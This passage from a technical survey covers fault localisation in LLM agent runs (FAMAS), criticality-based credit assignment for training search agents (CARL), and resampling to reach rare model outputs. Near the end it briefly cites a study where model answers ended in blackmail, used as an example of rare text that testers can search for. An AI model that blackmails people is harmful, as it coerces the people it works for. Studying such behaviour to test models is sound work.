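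$K_\lambda$ is the same formula, except that a run counts for less if it repeats the step. $\beta$ is the step's share of all the agent's actions, and $\gamma$ is the share of the agent's runs that include the step. $f$ is the number of times the step occurs in the original failed run. With $\lambda$ set to 0.9, $\alpha$ is 1 for a step that occurs once and 7.6 for one that occurs twice. The two factors in brackets together can't exceed 4, so repetition very strongly influences the score. This can help when an agent keeps retrying a bad search, but it could also push a harmless repeated step to the top of the ranking.

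The table shows how often each method identified the right agent and the right step. The researchers gave GPT-4o the correct answer to the task, which makes the comparison fairer because FAMAS also requires information about which runs succeeded.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 24% | 14% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 55% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 35% | 20% |
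| Repeated runs with Tarantula | 3% | 2% |
| Repeated runs with Ochiai | 54% | 22% |
| Repeated runs with Kulczynski2 | 54% | 21% |
| Full FAMAS | 58% | 29% |

FAMAS finds the right step about twice as often as guessing but still misses it in seven cases out of ten. Some of the improvement may be specific to this dataset, because the researchers tested different values of $\lambda$ on the same 184 failures, and FAMAS found the right step in 46 to 54 of them, depending on the value. The method took 105 minutes per failure on average, mostly to repeat the runs and process the logs.

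Tarantula did badly mainly because it needs successful runs for comparison, and some tasks had none. It also gives the same top score to every step that occurs only in failed runs, and the researchers counted a tie as a miss.

Because FAMAS doesn't make random changes, it can also rank a symptom as a cause. If an early search error always leads the system to report the same wrong answer, that answer will appear in every failed run and no successful one. Reporting it would get a perfect Kulczynski2 score, like the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", although the search error caused the failure. A tester could resample at each suspicious step and check whether the success rate changes.

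### Using importance to train an agent

*CARL* (Shen, Zhang et al., 2026) uses importance to decide which steps an agent should learn from. Its agents answer questions by searching for and reading web pages or documents. A common training method, GRPO, compares complete runs on the same question and gives every step in a run the same credit. This rewards useless steps in successful runs and penalises good ones in failed runs.

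They define the criticality of a state as the standard deviation of the final reward when the agent resamples its action there and always takes the likeliest action afterwards:

$$C(s) = \operatorname{std}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[R(s,a)\big]$$

Resampling made almost no difference in more than half of 294 states from 70 questions, while about 10 per cent of the states had a criticality above 0.4. If the reward is either 0 or 1, criticality can be at most 0.5, which happens when half the actions lead to success.

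Measuring criticality during training would be too slow, so CARL uses the entropy of the agent's actions instead. It samples several actions and calculates how unlikely they are on average, adjusting for their length. The measured effect size implies that a high-criticality state would have higher entropy than a low-criticality one about 71 per cent of the time, which makes entropy a useful but rough guide. For example, an agent may have many ways to word the same search, which raises the entropy even if the wording doesn't matter.

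During training, CARL starts extra runs from high-entropy states where it has tried few actions. It credits each action with the change in expected reward. If half the runs from a state succeed but three-quarters succeed after a certain search, that search gets a credit of 0.25. The agent doesn't learn from steps where CARL tried only one action.

The table gives average scores on seven question sets. F1 measures how many words the agent's answer shares with the correct one, and the judge score is the fraction of answers that a language model accepts as correct.

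| Agent | F1, GRPO | F1, CARL | Judge, GRPO | Judge, CARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 33.3 | 34.0 | 32.5 | 33.2 |
| 7 billion parameters | 46.3 | 48.5 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| 4 billion, reasoning, up to 10 actions | 57.0 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 60.5 |
| 4 billion, reasoning, up to 32 actions | 57.4 | 59.2 | 59.7 | 61.9 |

The gains are small but consistent. In the last row, CARL also learned from 72 per cent fewer actions, although it generated 23 per cent more. When Shen and colleagues chose the starting states at random in the 10-action setting, F1 fell from 58.4 to 56.2, below GRPO's 57.0. This is good evidence that entropy helps choose where to train, but it doesn't show that each state's score is accurate.

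### Reaching rare text

Resampling fits the model's own behaviour, but it explores less than a mutant execution. If a tester cuts an ordinary run at a point chosen in advance and resamples the rest under the same settings, the result is another ordinary run, so a state that occurs in 1 ordinary run out of 1,000 will occur in about 1 resampled run out of 1,000. The settings can also exclude some text completely. Bogdan's and Macar's teams both let the model choose only among the most likely words that together make up 95 per cent of the probability.

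Rare mistakes also have little effect on scores that average over the model's own choices. If 1 per cent of an agent's possible actions in a state turn certain success into failure, CARL's criticality there is only about 0.1. If the default action were chosen to cause that mistake, the state would rank as very important.

A tester can get unusual text by starting from an unusual run, as Macar and colleagues did when they selected answers that ended in blackmail. Hand-written edits can produce any text, but the result may reflect how the model treats text that doesn't fit its context. A tester needs to know this if a person or another program might insert such text in practice. None of these studies measured how many rare states each approach reaches.

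Searching for rare sentences that the model itself writes may be practical. Sentences in Bogdan and colleagues' maths answers averaged about 29 tokens (word fragments), so sampling 1,000 possible next sentences would take about as much text as seven complete answers. On average, those samples would include one sentence with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The tester could then continue from that sentence and look for another rare one. Finding two in a row this way would take about 2,000 samples, compared with a million complete runs if both had to occur by chance.
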